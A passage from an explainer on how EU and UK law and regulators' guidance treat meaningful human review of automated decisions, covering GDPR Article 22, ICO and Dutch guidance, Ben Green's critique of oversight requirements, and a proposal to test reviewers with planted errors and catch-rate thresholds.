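The article is part of a binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

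The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already makes hurried review risky. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Under European regulators' guidelines, a company can't avoid this rule with a token human check. If a bank employee approves the software's loan refusals at one per second, a court could decide that the software made the decisions alone.

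The UK has a similar test. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, explains in its guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* that a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that covers the police and other law enforcement bodies, has used the same definition in full since February 2026. It requires anyone applying the test to consider how far profiling led to the decision, but doesn't mention time.

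Official advice says more about time, but companies don't have to follow it:

- The EDPS paper of 2025 asks organisations to give reviewers appropriate and sufficient time. It notes that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than deciding whether they broke the law. The paper says it offers no legal interpretation. A checklist that the EDPS (2026) later published for EU institutions is a self-assessment tool and not a formal test of compliance.
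- The Dutch regulator's consultation draft of March 2025 says that less time makes human intervention less meaningful, but that there is "no ideal time unit". It recommends finding out how long reviewers need before an algorithm goes into use. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* dates the final guidance to 23 July 2025.
- The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, expects a manageable caseload, appropriate time and a log of overrides with reasons. It lists tests with deliberately misleading information as an option.

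The British advice may change. From 31 March to 29 May, the ICO (2026) consulted on new draft guidance about automated decisions. Its consultation notice still refers to a forthcoming final version, so organisations should check whether the ICO has published it before relying on the draft.

Laws that cover everything from loan applications to medical scans understandably set no minimum review time. Narrower rules do, such as the 10 seconds that drivers of automated cars get to take over, and nuclear regulators require proof that operators have time to spare. A legislature could set a minimum for one kind of decision, such as 2 minutes for each rejected insurance claim, but a doctor could let the 2 minutes pass without opening the patient's file. A requirement that reviewers catch a certain share of errors is harder to evade, though it costs more to check.

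### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human review can do harm. People often can't correct an algorithm reliably, but the requirement lets an agency present a faulty algorithm as safe. When the algorithm then hurts someone, the agency and the software company can blame the employee who approved the decision. The Dutch regulator relays a similar warning from Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, that human intervention can act as a band-aid on an already broken process.

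IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, its providers relied on doctors to catch unsafe recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. The promise of human review can also weaken the case for fixing the software, since reviewers are supposed to catch any remaining errors.

The strongest reply is that a regulator can require proof that review works as a condition of using the system. An agency would then have to show how many errors its staff catch before harm occurs, under normal workloads, instead of pointing to the employee who signs off. If it couldn't, it would have to change the system or stop using it. Green himself makes a similar proposal, under which agencies would support their plans for human oversight with evidence and get public approval before adopting an algorithm. Johann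 Laux, whose work the EDPS discusses, wants organisations to publish the results of tests of human oversight.

The required catch rate should apply to the lower end of the confidence interval. If a regulator requires 60%, an agency that catches 8 of 10 planted errors would fail despite its 80% rate, because the interval runs from about 44% to 97%. An agency that catches 160 of 200 has the same rate but would pass, because the lower end is about 74%. This gives agencies a reason to run larger tests. They would also have to repeat the test after a major change to the software, staff or workload. Someone independent should choose the errors, because an agency could choose easy ones.

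This answers much, but not all, of Green's objection. Testers can't plant kinds of errors that nobody has thought of, so a system can pass the test and still fail in a new way. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer to test against. And a high catch rate doesn't show that a system should exist. The Dutch regulator warns that attention to the details of human intervention can hide the fact that a decision is unethical. One of its examples is an algorithm that labels schoolchildren as slackers, which may be a bad idea even if teachers correct every wrong label.
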